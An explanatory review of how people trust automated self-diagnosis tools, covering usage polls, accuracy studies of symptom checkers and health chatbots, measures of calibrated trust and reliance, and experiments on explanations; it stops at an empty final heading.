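# What Makes People Trust Automated Self-Diagnosis Tools: Explanations, Medical Authority and Errors

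## Self-diagnosis tools and what it means to trust one

A self-diagnosis tool is software that gives a lay person (someone without medical training) a possible diagnosis, or advice on whether to seek care, with no clinician involved. Three kinds are in wide use: symptom checkers, which ask the user a series of questions; apps that assess a photograph, such as one of a mole; and general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models (AI systems that produce text). Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues note in *Symptom checkers* (2026) that several health systems officially encourage people to use symptom checkers because the tools might take pressure off emergency services. Whether they can depends partly on how often they are right and partly on whether people believe them when they should.

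### What the user sees

A user of a symptom checker types in a complaint, answers questions about it, and receives a list of likely conditions with their probabilities, triage advice, or both. Triage advice is a recommendation to manage the problem at home, see a doctor, or seek emergency care. Most current checkers run on explicit rules and probabilities that link symptoms to diseases, so they can use only the answers to questions their designers included.

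A photo app needs much less from its user, who photographs a patch of skin and gets a verdict. The verdict may be narrow, such as whether a mole looks suspicious, or a match from a long list of conditions. Google announced an app meant to recognise 288 conditions of the skin, hair and nails from users' photographs. In *Existing Barriers Faced by and Future Design Recommendations for Direct-to-Consumer Health Care*, a review of 32 studies of consumer health apps, He, Zheng and Ding (2023) point out that the data behind Google's app lacked diversity, so it could miss or overdiagnose disease in patients who are not white. A user with dark skin could not tell from the result alone that it might be less accurate for them.

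A chatbot lets users write whatever comes to mind instead of filling in a form. It replies in prose, and they can continue the conversation for as long as they like. Between late 2025 and early 2026, large technology companies released health versions that connect to medical records and wearable devices. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) treats these as a new class of consumer product.

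### One headache, two tools

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has had a headache for two days. She opens a symptom checker, which asks for her age and sex, where the pain is, and whether it came on suddenly or slowly. It also asks about fever, a stiff neck and changes in her vision, and she answers no to each. These questions help separate the rare dangerous headache from the ordinary one, because a sudden, violent onset can mean bleeding in the brain, and fever with a stiff neck can mean meningitis. The result might list tension headache first and migraine second, each with a percentage, followed by triage advice. That advice will probably be to see a doctor. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which checkers suggested a medical consultation in 85% and 86% of episodes.

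Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Axios in *The era of Doctor AI is already here* that a doctor told "I have a headache" would ask to hear more rather than answer "migraine", and that chatbots do not naturally do this. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, said that real conversations usually run over several turns, with follow-up questions from the model. Monica Agrawal of Duke University thinks that if a user mistakenly writes that her migraine is back, a chatbot is more likely than a doctor to reinforce the mistake. The chatbot's final answer is a few fluent paragraphs that mix possible causes, remedies and triage advice, usually without percentages.

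Either way the software stops there. She books an appointment or she takes a painkiller and goes to bed.

### How many people use them

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of all adults, 27% had used it to look up symptoms or conditions, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is a form of triage. More people still get health information from health professionals (80%) and search engines (68%), but many search engines now place an AI-written summary above their results, so the share of adults exposed to AI health information is probably higher than 32%.

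Use of AI for health information is growing quickly. In a May poll of 2,480 adults by KFF (2026), 29% used it at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI reported in January that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. Most users in the March poll (65%) gave speed as a major reason for using AI. About one in five named the cost of seeing a provider, and about as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

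### How often the tools are right

Symptom checkers did poorly in early tests. In 2015 Semigran and colleagues tested 23 of them and found that they listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of cases. Four of the 23 always recommended professional help, by design.

Studies since then have found that accuracy varies widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of triage advice. Symptom checkers were right in 11.5% to 90% of cases, language models in 57.8% to 76%, and lay people without a tool in 47.3% to 62.4%. A carefully built checker can do very well. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) tested one on cases that had reached regulators because the original triage was wrong, and it scored 91% for accuracy and 94% for safety.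 But people downloading a checker have little way of knowing where in that range it falls.

A single accuracy figure also hides how many people a cautious checker refers unnecessarily. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues calculate this from the 85% referral rate, assuming that 20 of every 100 people truly need a professional and that the checker catches 90% of those, or 18. Since it refers 85 people in all, the other 67 could have stayed at home. The checker correctly reassures only 13 of the 80 people who don't need a professional, or 16%. On the same assumptions, 21% of the people it refers need to go, barely above the 20% in the whole group, so a referral gives the user almost no information about whether they need a doctor.

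Chatbots tend to fail at a different point. A study in *JAMA Network Open*, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, gave 29 written cases to 21 models during 2025. With only the sparse information of a first encounter, the models went wrong about 80% of the time because they settled on an answer too early, but they did well once the case was nearly complete. Axios reported another test in which ChatGPT rated about half of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. Singhal replied that OpenAI's GPT-5 models, then its latest, correctly refer nearly 99% of emergencies. Newer models have replaced most of those in both tests, so the figures are more useful for showing a weakness to look for than for judging any current product. Even so, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (March 2026) found that a model giving advice in Japanese also persistently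 under-rated warning signs.

The strongest AI systems of 2026 beat doctors at diagnosis on hard written cases. In April a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported in *Science* that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed physicians, including on real cases from an emergency department. In one example from Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model picked out a patient's history of lupus from the medical records. On 22 October Microsoft published a study in *Science*, announced as *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft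 AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

MAI-DxO works in steps, choosing questions about the patient's history, selecting tests based on the answers, and revising its list of possible diagnoses as results come in. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how a single language model plays five doctors with different jobs. One keeps the ranked list of diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one.

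That paper also shows that its set-up is very different from a person at home using a phone. The "patient" is a second language model that has the whole case file and answers each question in clinical language. When the system orders a test that is not in the file, the second model makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who checked 508 of its answers flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate, so the simulation is a fair test of diagnostic reasoning. But the simulated patient never forgets when the pain began or misunderstands a question, and the opening summary of one case already includes a blood measurement. A lay user also cannot order a scan. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, made a similar complaint about earlier multiple-choice tests. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft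 develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). In Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess, patients will talk to the system themselves.

Written cases leave out the patient's confusion. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues argue that they also reflect what their writers expect an illness to look like, while real complaints are vaguer. A clinician also sees how ill someone looks, notices how they describe the pain, and can examine them. An Oxford trial of chatbots with the public found that accuracy drops sharply when untrained people supply the information. Nobody has properly measured accuracy in the setting where people use these tools. True emergencies may make up only 0.5% of home episodes, so a study would have to follow 62,000 episodes to include 310 emergencies, enough for a reasonably precise estimate. The two largest studies of the general population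 checked the outcome for fewer than 200 people each.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a tool when a mistake could harm them. Someone who enters made-up symptoms for fun is not showing trust, because a mistake would not harm them.

A tool's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust, which depends mainly on how often it is right. A symptom checker that gives the right triage advice in 90% of cases is more trustworthy than one that does so in 11.5%, even if nobody believes its advice.

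Reliance is whether users follow a tool's advice, regardless of how much they say they trust it. People may rely on a tool they say they distrust, or ignore the advice of one they say they trust. For example, a man might tell his daughter that he would never trust a chatbot with his health, then go to bed with a sore calf that night instead of calling a doctor because a chatbot suggested a strained muscle. A woman might give her symptom checker five stars and recommend it to friends, but ignore its advice to have a lingering cough checked within the week.

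Both people are invented, but surveys and interviews suggest that many real people resemble them. The West Health-Gallup Center surveyed about 5,600 US adults in a study published in April 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a third of respondents used AI and trusted it, a third used it without trusting it, and the rest were unsure. By contrast, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues mention surveys, and a discussion with their own patient panel, suggesting that some people skip the triage advice and read the list of diagnoses, partly for entertainment.

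Poll numbers about trust are hard to interpret. In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Good experiences may have increased users' trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to try it, and a single poll cannot distinguish these explanations. The poll also does not show how much users relied on AI. Some 58% of them later followed up with a doctor, but that figure includes both people who went on the chatbot's advice and people who went because they did not believe it. Neither figure shows whether the trust was deserved, which depends on whether it was calibrated, meaning high where the tool is accurate and low where it is not.

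### Why self-diagnosis is a hard case

Someone who asks a tool about a headache usually has no quick way to check the answer, unlike a driver whose navigation app picks a bad route. Liu and Liu call this the verification gap: people without clinical expertise often cannot scrutinise a medical answer themselves, and about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy. Wachter argued that a doctor who consults a chatbot can notice when a response does not apply to the case, but the average patient probably cannot. In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot.

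Waiting to see what happens does not reliably show whether the tool was right either. Most headaches go away, so if the woman's checker named a tension headache when she had a migraine, the pain would probably still fade and she may well credit the tool. To establish the truth for research, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues would follow each person after the episode, collect the treatment records, and have a panel of clinicians decide in retrospect what the illness was and what advice would have been right. No one does this for an ordinary user. A poor tool can therefore build a good reputation over years of minor complaints, and may not be properly tested until the user has a serious one.

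Users also bear the consequences of a tool's errors. Liu and Liu argue that selling these systems directly to consumers shifts risk onto them, because responsibility for bad advice is spread among developers, the companies that deploy the systems and health care institutions, and an injured user has limited recourse. False reassurance can delay care, and false alarm can lead to needless visits and worry. The West Health-Gallup survey estimated that about 14 million people had skipped seeing a provider because of something they got from AI, but the estimate does not show how many of them were right to do so.

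Distrusting the tool can also cause harm. Wachter asked of people who turn to chatbots, "without it, what would you have done?" Someone with no doctor to ring has to rely on their own judgement, and in the studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, people without aid chose the right level of care only about half to three-fifths of the time. If the checker correctly tells that person to go to an emergency department, and they ignore it because they think it sends everybody there, they bear the harm of that mistake.

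## Measuring whether trust matches accuracy

A person who ignores a symptom checker because it sends everyone to the emergency department might be right to distrust it. To find out, a researcher has to compare the person's trust with the tool's accuracy. Trust is calibrated when the two match. Overtrust means trusting a tool more than its accuracy warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less.

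The ideas of calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust come from research on autopilots, ships and factories. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) plot people's trust against a machine's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust (which they call distrust) below. In one of their examples of overtrust, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

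### Trust in the tool and trust in the answer

A user whose trust sits exactly on that diagonal can still make poor decisions. Lee and See add two properties that help to explain why. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who trusts a checker that is right 30% of the time about as much as one that is right 90% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to one part of the tool, or to one moment. A user might trust a checker with rashes but not with chest pain, or trust it less today because her symptoms are hard to put into words. Trust that reflects only a tool's long-run record has low specificity, however well it fits that record.

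Suppose a symptom checker tells a man either to see a doctor or to stay at home, and is right 70% of the time. He knows this and follows its advice 70% of the time, so on average his trust matches its accuracy. But he has no medical knowledge, so he is as likely to reject a right answer as a wrong one. Over 100 complaints, he follows 49 of the 70 right answers and rejects 9 of the 30 wrong ones, so he does the right thing 58 times. He would have done the right thing 70 times if he had always followed the checker. If he had rejected only the 30 wrong answers, he would have been right every time while still following its advice 70% of the time.

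Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work through this arithmetic and give the general formula. Let the tool be right in a share *p* of two-way choices, and let the user follow a share *a* of its answers without being able to tell the good ones from the bad. The user is then right in a share

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is above one half, the user's expected accuracy rises steadily with *a*. So a user who can't tell which of the tool's answers are right can never be more accurate than the tool, and can match an imperfect tool only by following it every time.

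A tool's average accuracy helps people decide which tool to use, or whether to use one at all, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular answer is right.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

The obvious way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people rate four statements on a seven-point scale, among them "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Other researchers use longer questionnaires with 30 items. Questionnaires are inexpensive and measure an attitude that probably affects whether someone uses the tool again.

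But a single score for the whole tool can't show how trust changes from one answer to the next. It also can't be compared directly with accuracy. Participants in that experiment gave an average trust rating of about 4.4 out of 7 to an AI system that was 86% accurate, and nobody can say whether that is too much trust or too little. Rescaled to a percentage, 4.4 becomes 57%, but a person who ticks the middle of the scale does not necessarily expect the system to be right about half the time. Asking about each answer separately gives a better measure, though people may not separate trust from expected accuracy. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a UK study of AI advice on skin lesions, found that participants barely distinguished trusting a prediction from estimating its accuracy (a correlation of .87).

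Attitudes also predict behaviour only loosely. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the score explained only about 18% of the variation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also note that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

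A study that shows only a higher trust score has not shown an improvement. Kopka and colleagues found that checkers differ enormously in accuracy. If a developer tidies up a checker's layout and average trust rises from 4 to 5, the change probably helps people when the checker is one of the best and its users had been ignoring good advice. The same increase in trust does harm when the checker is one of the worst.

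Even with a good checker, people may extend the extra trust to its wrong answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in people's behaviour. Breaking an AI system's advice into finer parts improved people's reliance on it overall, but also made them less likely to overrule it when it was wrong.

### Decide, see the advice, decide again

Another way to measure trust is to watch what people do. A participant reads a case, say a two-day headache with no fever, and chooses a level of care. The participant then sees the tool's advice and can keep or change the first answer. Researchers repeat this with cases whose right answers they know. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of their 22 experiments.

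The first answer matters because people often agree with a tool by coincidence. If a participant would have chosen "see a doctor" anyway, and the checker recommends the same, her final answer matches the advice but shows nothing about reliance. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the participant and the tool start out both right or both wrong. That leaves the cases where exactly one of them is right, and these give two rates:

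**Relative AI reliance** = cases where the user was wrong, the tool was right and the user adopted its answer ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the tool was right

**Relative self-reliance** = cases where the user was right, the tool was wrong and the user kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the user was right and the tool was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 100%. A user who scores 100% on both always knows whether to believe the tool or their own judgment. Severe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, would give high relative AI reliance and a relative self-reliance near zero. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) scored about 64% and 65% respectively.

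### Opposite failures, almost the same score

In an invented example, users work through a set of cases with a symptom checker. In 40 cases the user is wrong at first and the tool is right, and in 20 the user is right and the tool is wrong.

| | Adopts the tool's right answer (of 40) | Resists the tool's wrong answer (of 20) | Correct at the end (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 36 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 40 |
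| Group B | 20 (50%) | 18 (90%) | 38 |
| Group C | 36 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 54 |

Groups A and B have similar results in the last column, but they use the tool differently. Group A accepts nearly all of the tool's advice, and its 40 correct answers are exactly what it would have got by following the tool every time. Group B rejects half of the good advice. Group A would benefit from reasons to doubt the tool, and Group B from reasons to believe it, so a change that helps one group could easily hurt the other.

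The near-tie also depends on the mix of cases. If both groups kept the same habits but faced 20 cases where only the tool is right and 40 where only the user is right, Group A would finish with 26 correct answers and Group B with 46. Final accuracy depends on how good the tool and the user are as well as on how the user treats the advice, and the two rates separate these factors.

Another common measure is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the tool's answer, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. Group A switches in 52 of the 60 cases and Group B in 22. A perfect group would switch in 40, but a group that switched in 40 cases picked at random would get only about 33 answers right.

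Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this to separate the losses a group incurs by following the tool too often or too seldom from those it incurs by following it in the wrong cases. They calculate how well the group could have scored with the same number of switches, chosen perfectly. With 52 switches, Group A could have taken all 40 right answers and used the other 12 on wrong ones, for a score of 48. It therefore lost 12 cases by switching too often and another 8 by switching in the wrong cases. Group B could have scored 42 with its 22 switches, so it lost 18 cases by switching too seldom and 4 by switching in the wrong cases.

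The split is useful because the remedies differ. People who misjudge a tool's overall accuracy may only need to see its accuracy figure. People who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones need better information about each case, or more reason to think it through. (The example assumes that a perfect user could get all 60 cases right. Guo and colleagues compare people with the best that anyone could do using the information provided, which in medicine is often well short of perfect.)

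The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows that a questionnaire and a two-step task can give very different results for the same change. Two hundred people decided whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI system's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the system was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw only the verdict, while the others also saw highlights on the words that had counted most towards it. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlights and 39% with them. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (72% without highlights, 69% with them), and neither did average trust scores (4.45 and 4.40). A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlights had no effect. The gain in relative AI reliance was only borderline statistically significant, and judging hotel reviews is very different from assessing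 chest pain, so the experiment is better evidence about the measures than about highlights.

Schoeffer and colleagues object to two-step tasks because many real decisions include no separate first decision, and because people may cling to a first guess once they have made it. Ventura and colleagues note that committing to an answer before seeing the advice is also a known way to reduce overtrust. Participants may therefore look more careful in the laboratory than they would be at home, where people usually have a hunch before opening an app but don't have to write it down.

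Raees and Papangelis criticise the field for testing mostly lay people and online crowd workers. This is less of a problem for research on self-diagnosis tools, since lay people are the ones who use them. The low stakes seem a more serious problem. A paid participant who misjudges a stranger's headache loses only a few cents, so these tasks measure reliance without much of the vulnerability that distinguishes trust from reliance.

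Relying on a tool only when it is right does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI system is right. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, and the system is right only 10% of the time. If both follow the system only when it is right, they end up 82% and 55% accurate. Similarly, a user who spots every wrong answer from a symptom checker still has to work out the correct diagnosis.

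### Rare emergencies and unequal mistakes

Average accuracy is a poor standard for judging trust when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose that five of every 1,000 episodes of illness at home are emergencies (the 0.5% share that Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues thought possible), and that a tool gives the right advice in 95% of the ordinary episodes but in only half of the emergencies. Its overall accuracy is still almost 95%, so a user who expects it to be right 95% of the time is well calibrated on average but trusts it far too much in the five episodes that could kill someone.

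Real products can be uneven in this way. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer tool OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, it did well on the two middle levels of urgency but rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that it recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and the early stages of respiratory failure. Trusting that version with all emergencies, or with none, would therefore not have matched its accuracy.

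Tools may do better in smaller tests because those tests can leave out less familiar emergencies. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both caught all five emergencies, but the five included a stroke and sepsis, and a tool can recognize those and still miss less familiar ones.

Every accuracy figure depends on the mix of cases tested. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found 89% accuracy across six models on 50 cases, 25 of which were emergencies. A tool that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% on that set, but it would score 0.5% on the 1,000 home episodes above. A tool therefore has no single accuracy for trust to match, and a study of calibration has to specify which cases it means, preferably the ones users bring to the tool.

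Some mistakes also do more harm than others, which the two reliance rates don't measure. Suppose that in the invented example, all the tool's wrong answers tell someone with an emergency to stay at home, and all the users' own wrong answers lead to needless visits. Group A then has 16 missed emergencies and 4 needless visits, and Group B has 2 missed emergencies and 20 needless visits. If a needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 50, Group A's mistakes add up to 804 units and Group B's to 120.

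If the tool instead errs by sending healthy people to hospital, and users err by staying at home when they shouldn't, Group A's weighted error total falls to 216 and Group B's rises to 1,002. The sceptics are much safer with a tool that reassures too easily, and the believers with one that refers too readily. The factor of 50 is arbitrary, but the groups would also swap places with any factor well above one. Guo and colleagues include such weights in their method by scoring decisions by their payoff, and it seems hard to justify doing anything else for triage.

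### When good judgement meets bad luck

Someone can also be right to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is 60% accurate and a system that is 99.999% accurate. The person should obviously follow the system, but in the one case in 100,000 where it errs, doing so counts as overreliance under the usual definition. Fok and Weld call that definition outcome-graded. They prefer a strategy-graded one, under which reliance is appropriate when the person could expect the system to do better than they would alone. For example, two people might enter identical symptoms into a symptom checker and get identical reassurance, but one of them might have an early bleed in the brain that neither they nor the checker could have detected. Under outcome grading, that person was wrong to rely on the checker and the other was right.

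Relative self-reliance is also graded by outcomes, so it has the same problem. Schemmer and colleagues accept this, noting that some errors have no pattern anyone could notice and that 100% on both rates is a theoretical goal. A relative self-reliance of 70% might therefore be close to the best possible on one set of cases and a sign of carelessness on another. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by comparing two groups on the same cases, but not if they judge a single group by its distance from 100%.

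Strategy grading is difficult too, because someone has to estimate how accurate the tool and the user would be on this kind of case. Fok and Weld suggest that people can make part of this estimate from the tool's answer. This could work well for the cautious checker in Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues' calculation. Of the 15 people it reassures, 13 can stay at home, but only 18 of the 85 it refers need a professional. A user who knew this could reasonably give much more weight to "stay at home" than to "see a doctor". Whether to see the doctor anyway would then depend on how bad it would be to be one of the 18 and not go.

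## Kinds of explanation and their effect on trust

Developers of many self-diagnosis tools include explanations, hoping that people will trust an answer more if they can see some of the reasons for it. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Six explanations of the same result

A man photographs a mole on his back and answers an app's questions about it. The app reports that the mole may be a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It could explain that result in at least six ways.

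| Explanation | What the man might see |
|---|---|
| Input influence | "The uneven edge and the recent growth counted most." |
| Social proof | "8,000 people with moles like yours had melanoma." |
| Counterfactual | "If the mole had not grown, the result would have been 'harmless'." |
| Highlighted image regions | His own photograph, with one edge of the mole coloured red |
| Similar past images | Three other patients' moles, all confirmed melanomas |
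| Generated text | Two paragraphs on why doctors worry about moles that change |

Working out which facts counted most takes some calculation. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, use a fictional 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk from such facts, puts her risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet at 31.9%. The simplest method resets one fact to the value for a healthy 40-year-old, leaves the others alone, and runs the calculation again:

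influence of a fact = her risk − her risk with that fact reset

Difficulty swallowing gets 30.8 percentage points, meaning that her risk would be about 1% without it. Age gets 28.7 and indigestion 22.1. The six influences on the list add up to 108 points, over three times her whole risk, because each symptom matters more when the others are present. A patient would therefore be wrong to read 30.8 as the share of her risk that comes from difficulty swallowing. SHAP, a more elaborate method, averages each fact's effect over many combinations of the others, so the parts add up properly, but it is hard to describe in a sentence.

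Highlighted regions mark the pixels in a photograph that most influenced the result. The highlights can look sensible even when the result is unreliable. In one case from Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion study, the AI system gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100, and its highlights overlapped 90% with an expert's outline. But the image was so unlike the system's training images that its reliability score was only 11.

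To show similar past images, a tool searches its training data for the closest matches, and the user has to judge how close they are. Social proof reduces the search results to a single number. The number in the table has no denominator, so the man can't estimate his risk from it. 8,000 melanomas would be alarming among 10,000 similar moles but not among ten million.

### Explaining how and explaining why

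A "how" explanation describes the way a system reached its answer, while a "why" explanation gives the reason for that answer rather than another. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, take the distinction from philosophy, where David Lewis argued that why questions usually contain a hidden comparison. A woman whose symptom checker suggests migraine may wonder why it isn't a tension headache. Her nausea would explain this, since tension headaches rarely cause it. But it wouldn't explain why the checker suggested migraine rather than a brain tumour, because tumours can cause nausea too. The checker would have to ask her which comparison she has in mind.

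The counterfactual is the clearest "why" explanation because it gives the alternative and the fact that ruled it out. Social proof is a "how" explanation. Input influence could be either, and Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell how their participants interpreted it. The ten commercial symptom checkers they examined typically gave a one-sentence explanation that either named one or two symptoms or gave the number of similar people with the condition. None let users choose the kind of explanation.

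### Where a chatbot's explanation comes from

A tool that keeps explicit scores can show them to the user. *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a chatbot that does this. In one example, it tells the user that it is asking about chest pain because it is considering tuberculosis. When the user says no, the score for tuberculosis drops to 19% and the score for viral fever rises to 27%, so the user can see which answer changed the ranking.

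A general chatbot usually has no such set of scores. It writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, choosing one likely word after another. Some models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can shape the answer, but the model may also be responding to something in the question that it never writes down. If the user asks "why?" after seeing the answer, the reply is a justification written afterwards and can't have played any part in the answer.

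A justification that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer may still be medically sound, and that might be enough for a worried user. But the difference matters when the model reached its answer for a bad reason. If a model based its answer on a ruler lying beside the mole, an accurate report of its reasoning would mention the ruler, while a fluent explanation about uneven edges would hide the problem.

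### The theory of the information gap

Woodcock and colleagues base their account of why an explanation should increase trust on the economist George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, which holds that people become curious when they notice a difference between what they know and what they want to know. In their account, a surprising diagnosis creates such a gap and a good explanation fills it. The user then understands the illness better, and that understanding leads them to trust the tool.

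The theory implies that explanations should matter most for unfamiliar diseases, because someone who already knows what a migraine is learns little from an explanation of one. Woodcock and colleagues also expected "why" explanations to work best, since they match the questions people ask each other. "Why" explanations also take less effort to understand, because they only have to distinguish one possibility from another.

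People also tend to like explanations with few causes. In an older experiment that Woodcock and colleagues describe, participants considered why a woman had gained weight and felt tired and sick. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one that gave each symptom its own cause. This finding may not fully carry over to medicine, though, because in other experiments, in more natural settings, people wanted more complex explanations, especially of complex events.

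Users of a symptom checker want to know what is causing their symptoms, while the company or health service behind it wants them to trust it enough to follow its triage advice. An explanation that earns this trust may do little to help users understand the cause of their symptoms.

### Migraine or temporal arteritis

Woodcock and colleagues tested the theory on 750 people in the UK, none of them seeking help for symptoms. Each watched a video of about three minutes in which a chatbot questioned someone with head pain. The chatbot diagnosed either migraine, which affects about one person in seven, or temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that affects roughly 0.035% of people over 50. It then gave one of three explanations, or none.

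- **Input influence** named two symptoms: a slow-starting headache and nausea for migraine, or severe pain at the temples and a painful scalp and jaw for temporal arteritis.
- **Social proof** stated that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received the same diagnosis.
- **The counterfactual** for migraine was that without the nausea the chatbot would have suggested a tension headache. For temporal arteritis, it was that without the scalp and jaw pain it would have suggested a migraine.

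The researchers invented the figure of 8,217 and used it for both the common disease and the rare one. They chose a large number to make the explanation sound more impressive, because people in their pilot interviews thought that smaller numbers suggested a less advanced AI.

Participants then answered 12 questions about trust, covering their faith in the system, whether they would act on its advice, how satisfied they were and how well they understood. The four groups did not differ significantly for migraine (P = .65). The researchers call the difference for temporal arteritis marginally significant (P = .09), though it misses the usual .05 cut-off. Neither faith (P = .27) nor comprehension (P = .11) differed significantly when tested alone. The counterfactual explanation, which was favoured on theoretical grounds, did not clearly do better than the others.

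The disease made more difference. Trust scores for the two diseases differed among people who saw input influence (P = .001), no explanation (P = .006) or social proof (P = .049), and the difference narrowly missed significance with the counterfactual (P = .053). Only the first two results would remain significant after a strict correction for running four tests. People shown input influence had more faith in the explanation of temporal arteritis than in that of migraine. Woodcock and colleagues suggest this is because a painful scalp and jaw are unusual enough to rule out most other illnesses, whereas many things cause a headache with nausea. People shown the counterfactual or no explanation reported understanding the migraine diagnosis better.

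The researchers read this as support for the information gap, but they didn't measure what participants knew about either disease and used rarity as a stand-in. The two diseases also differ in seriousness. About 70% of the migraine group thought migraine was not very serious, while about 90% of the temporal arteritis group thought temporal arteritis was moderately or very serious. The temporal arteritis video ended with the user booking an urgent appointment, and 71% of that group agreed that the patient should follow the advice, compared with 57% of the migraine group. Some of the temporal arteritis group may have agreed simply because they thought it wise to see a doctor about something that sounded frightening.

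Several features of the study could have hidden a real effect of explanations. Participants who saw no explanation still watched a long conversation in which the questions hinted at the diagnosis, followed by a description of the disease. The researchers had aimed for 200 people per explanation, enough to detect a small effect, and came close, but they then analysed the two diseases separately, which left only about 94 in each group. They also used a statistical procedure to sort the 12 questions into themes after the fact. This produced two themes for temporal arteritis and three for migraine, so "trust" was not defined in quite the same way for the two diseases. Participants were also watching a stranger's consultation, which is a weak substitute for having the headache themselves.

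The largest gap is that every diagnosis in the videos was right. A doctor had checked the material to avoid misleading anyone, which was ethically sensible but left participants with no errors to catch. Woodcock and colleagues nevertheless conclude that symptom checkers are not subject to automation bias, because many people disagreed with the advice. That doesn't follow, since automation bias shows up only when recommendations are wrong, and these people were doubting correct ones.

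Their written comments suggest a reason. Of the 195 people who left one, 59 worried that the chatbot might have missed a more serious disease, split about evenly between the two diagnoses. The counterfactual for temporal arteritis ruled out a migraine, but it would not have helped someone who was thinking of a stroke. Woodcock and colleagues recommend that symptom checkers find out which diseases a user has in mind and explain why those are less likely. This seems the most useful idea in the paper, although the experiment did not test it.

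### Explanations during the conversation

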